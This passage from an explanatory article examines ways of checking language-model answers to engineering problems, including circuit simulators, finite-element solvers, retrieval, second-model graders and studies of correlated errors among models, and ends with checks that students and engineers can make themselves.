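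The simulator missed one error because Gemini had misread how the parts of a circuit were connected. The simulator's input file contained the same misreading, so both methods gave the same wrong answer. On 43 problems from another textbook, the full system raised accuracy from 58.1% to 83.7%, but misread diagrams were still the main cause of failure.

In *AITEE* (2025), a tutoring system for electrical engineering, two models solved most types of circuit almost perfectly when they used a simulator. Some errors remained where the simulator's input and the question defined the direction of a current differently.

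### The right calculation for the wrong problem

In engineering, verification checks that a calculation is correct, and validation checks that it is the right calculation. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes them as solving the equations right and solving the right equations. Simulators and solvers mainly do verification.

A finite-element solver, for example, divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces and movements in each one. Yang and Wang used such a program to check the answer keys for their beam problems. But the user has to specify the supports. If the ends of the 4 m beam with a 10 kN load in the middle are entered as fixed, the solver will also give the wrong moment of 5 kN·m. If the language model that misread the supports also writes the input file, the solver will repeat its error.

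Two independent programs can also agree on a wrong answer. Nusrat tested the MedPhysBench answer keys by having a second program solve 60,000 generated problems. The two programs agreed almost to the last digit a computer can store, but both followed the same written specification, which contained an error in a rule for the thickness of shielding walls. Nusrat found the error only after testing the models, by reading the original standard, NCRP Report 151. Four answers from the best models had been marked wrong even though they followed the report on points that the questions misstated or left open.

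Rule-based systems offer the strongest guarantee of correct answers, but only for a narrow range of problems. Loubet and colleagues describe KnowTD, their group's earlier system, which solves thermodynamics problems from stored knowledge instead of predicting text. Its solutions are guaranteed to be correct, but it covers only problems about as simple as the easier set in the group's tests of language models, mostly single changes of state in an ideal gas. Building it was very tedious, and the group expects extending it to be just as slow.

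Loubet and colleagues suggest that such systems could check the answers of language models, but do not specify how to combine the two. The difficult part is probably turning an ordinary problem text into a form that the rules can use. If the problem is misread at this step, the answer will be wrong even if the rules guarantee a correct solution to the problem as entered. *Physics Supernova* (2025), which tested an AI system on physics olympiad problems, notes that no reliable automatic method exists for checking the step from a problem's wording to its formulas.

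### Looking up the source

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, such as textbooks or design standards, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. This is most useful for facts that are rare in training data, such as clause numbers.

Retrieval can also support a unit check. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system that looks for physical laws in data. Before the system calculates anything, a language model assigns dimensions such as length, mass and time to each quantity. The system then compares them with retrieved records and allows up to two rounds of corrections. A search for "viscosity" could still return the wrong record, because the word can mean either dynamic or kinematic viscosity, which have different units.

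A genuine source may also be the wrong one for the problem. Düzkar did not use the CoolProp library's values for air because their enthalpies differ from the usual textbook values by about 126 kJ/kg. Both sets are sound, and the difference mostly cancels when subtracting two values from the same source. A model that took the inlet enthalpy from a textbook and the outlet enthalpy from CoolProp could get the compressor's work wrong by more than half of the ideal 200 kJ/kg.

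The model can also misapply a passage. A search for "isentropic efficiency" might return the turbine formula, which multiplies by the efficiency, and the model could then cite a real textbook to support the wrong answer of 160 kJ/kg. Readers need to open the source and check that it covers the same machine, fluid and conditions. Evidence on how much retrieval improves engineering answers is much more limited than the evidence for circuit simulators.

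### A second model as grader

A second model can assess the method and explanation as well as the final number. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the Georgia Tech circuits group, tested this by having three models assess 283 student homework solutions to 119 problems. The models received each solution as typed text, with the official solution and the correct final answer, so they did not have to solve the problem or read a diagram.

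The paper's first author, a former teaching assistant on the course, then judged whether each assessment was correct. The table shows the share that were fully correct.

| Aspect of the homework | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 48% | 89% | 93% |
| Method | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Final answer | 47% | 84% | 84% |
| Arithmetic | 35% | 83% | 78% |
| Units | 53% | 90% | 72% |

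GPT-4o wrongly assessed the final answer in about one case in six, even when it was given the correct answer. Some of the answers it rejected were equal to the official ones but written differently, such as 26.4 cents instead of $0.264 and −16/6 ohms instead of −8/3. It also faulted correct methods that differed from the official one. Llama 3 70B was more lenient, which helped its scores for completeness and method because most students had done those parts well. It did worse on units, which students often left out.

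These models are old, and current ones would almost certainly make fewer such mistakes. A short program could also prevent many of them by converting both answers to the same units and comparing the numbers.

Grading is harder without an official solution. Nusrat gave the 12 models a colleague's calculation, either as a full worksheet or as only the final result. Half of the calculations were correct, and the other half each contained one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both formats and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. A checker that did no calculation would catch 37% of the errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, but most of the planted errors were large. Four of the other seven models raised significantly more false alarms when they saw only the result, so showing the working can help a weaker grader.

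If 1% of calculations were wrong, a model that caught 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct calculations would still be right in only about one of every five warnings. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) reports an even worse result for a Claude Opus model that inspected mathematical descriptions of how materials deform. When the model had no numerical tools, 97% of the descriptions it flagged were sound. Numerical tests are more trustworthy when they find a violation, because each violation is a concrete counterexample, but a pass shows only that the tests found no violation.

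A grader can also miss an error that it would not make itself. In another test, Nusrat used 20 worksheets in which a colleague had left out a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient. In one case, the omission changed the result by 3%. Three of the strongest models caught the omission in every worksheet, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 worksheets. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when given only the final number.

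### When models share an error

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of answers, from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, from 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

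Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade others, less accurate models scored too high because shared errors counted as correct, while models better than the grading model scored too low.

The same pattern appears in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for effective votes, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

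Adding weaker judges made the errors more varied but did not produce the most accurate verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

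Preference judgments and law questions are not engineering problems, and models might share fewer errors on numerical problems, which have many possible wrong answers. But models that make the same common mistake can still get the same wrong answer. For example, every model that multiplies by the compressor's efficiency gets exactly 160.

A different model can find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably generated. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from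 combining models.

### Who can make each check

Students can check units, signs, rough size and physical bounds by hand, and can put an answer back into the original equations. Many can also test a special or limiting case. These checks take practice. In a survey by Hofmann and colleagues, 31 physicists rated limiting cases as harder for students than unit checks and said their own courses could spend more time on such methods. Students who can write a line of code can also recompute an answer, provided they choose the formula themselves instead of copying it from the model.

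A teacher can build the more laborious checks into a course tool. The tool could reject impossible values, look up properties in a single named library, run a simulator and compare the result with a tested solution. It should also show how the model interpreted the problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues are developing a tool that turns the model's description of a circuit back into a diagram, so a person can compare it with the original. This comparison could reveal the kind of misreading their simulator missed.

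Other questions need an engineer's judgement, such as whether a support is closer to pinned or fixed, whether a compressor loses enough heat to matter, which edition of a standard applies and whether the problem leaves out a load. Software can calculate the consequences of each choice, and a second model can suggest overlooked alternatives. But the answer often depends on the real structure or machine, so the engineer may have to inspect it or ask for more data.
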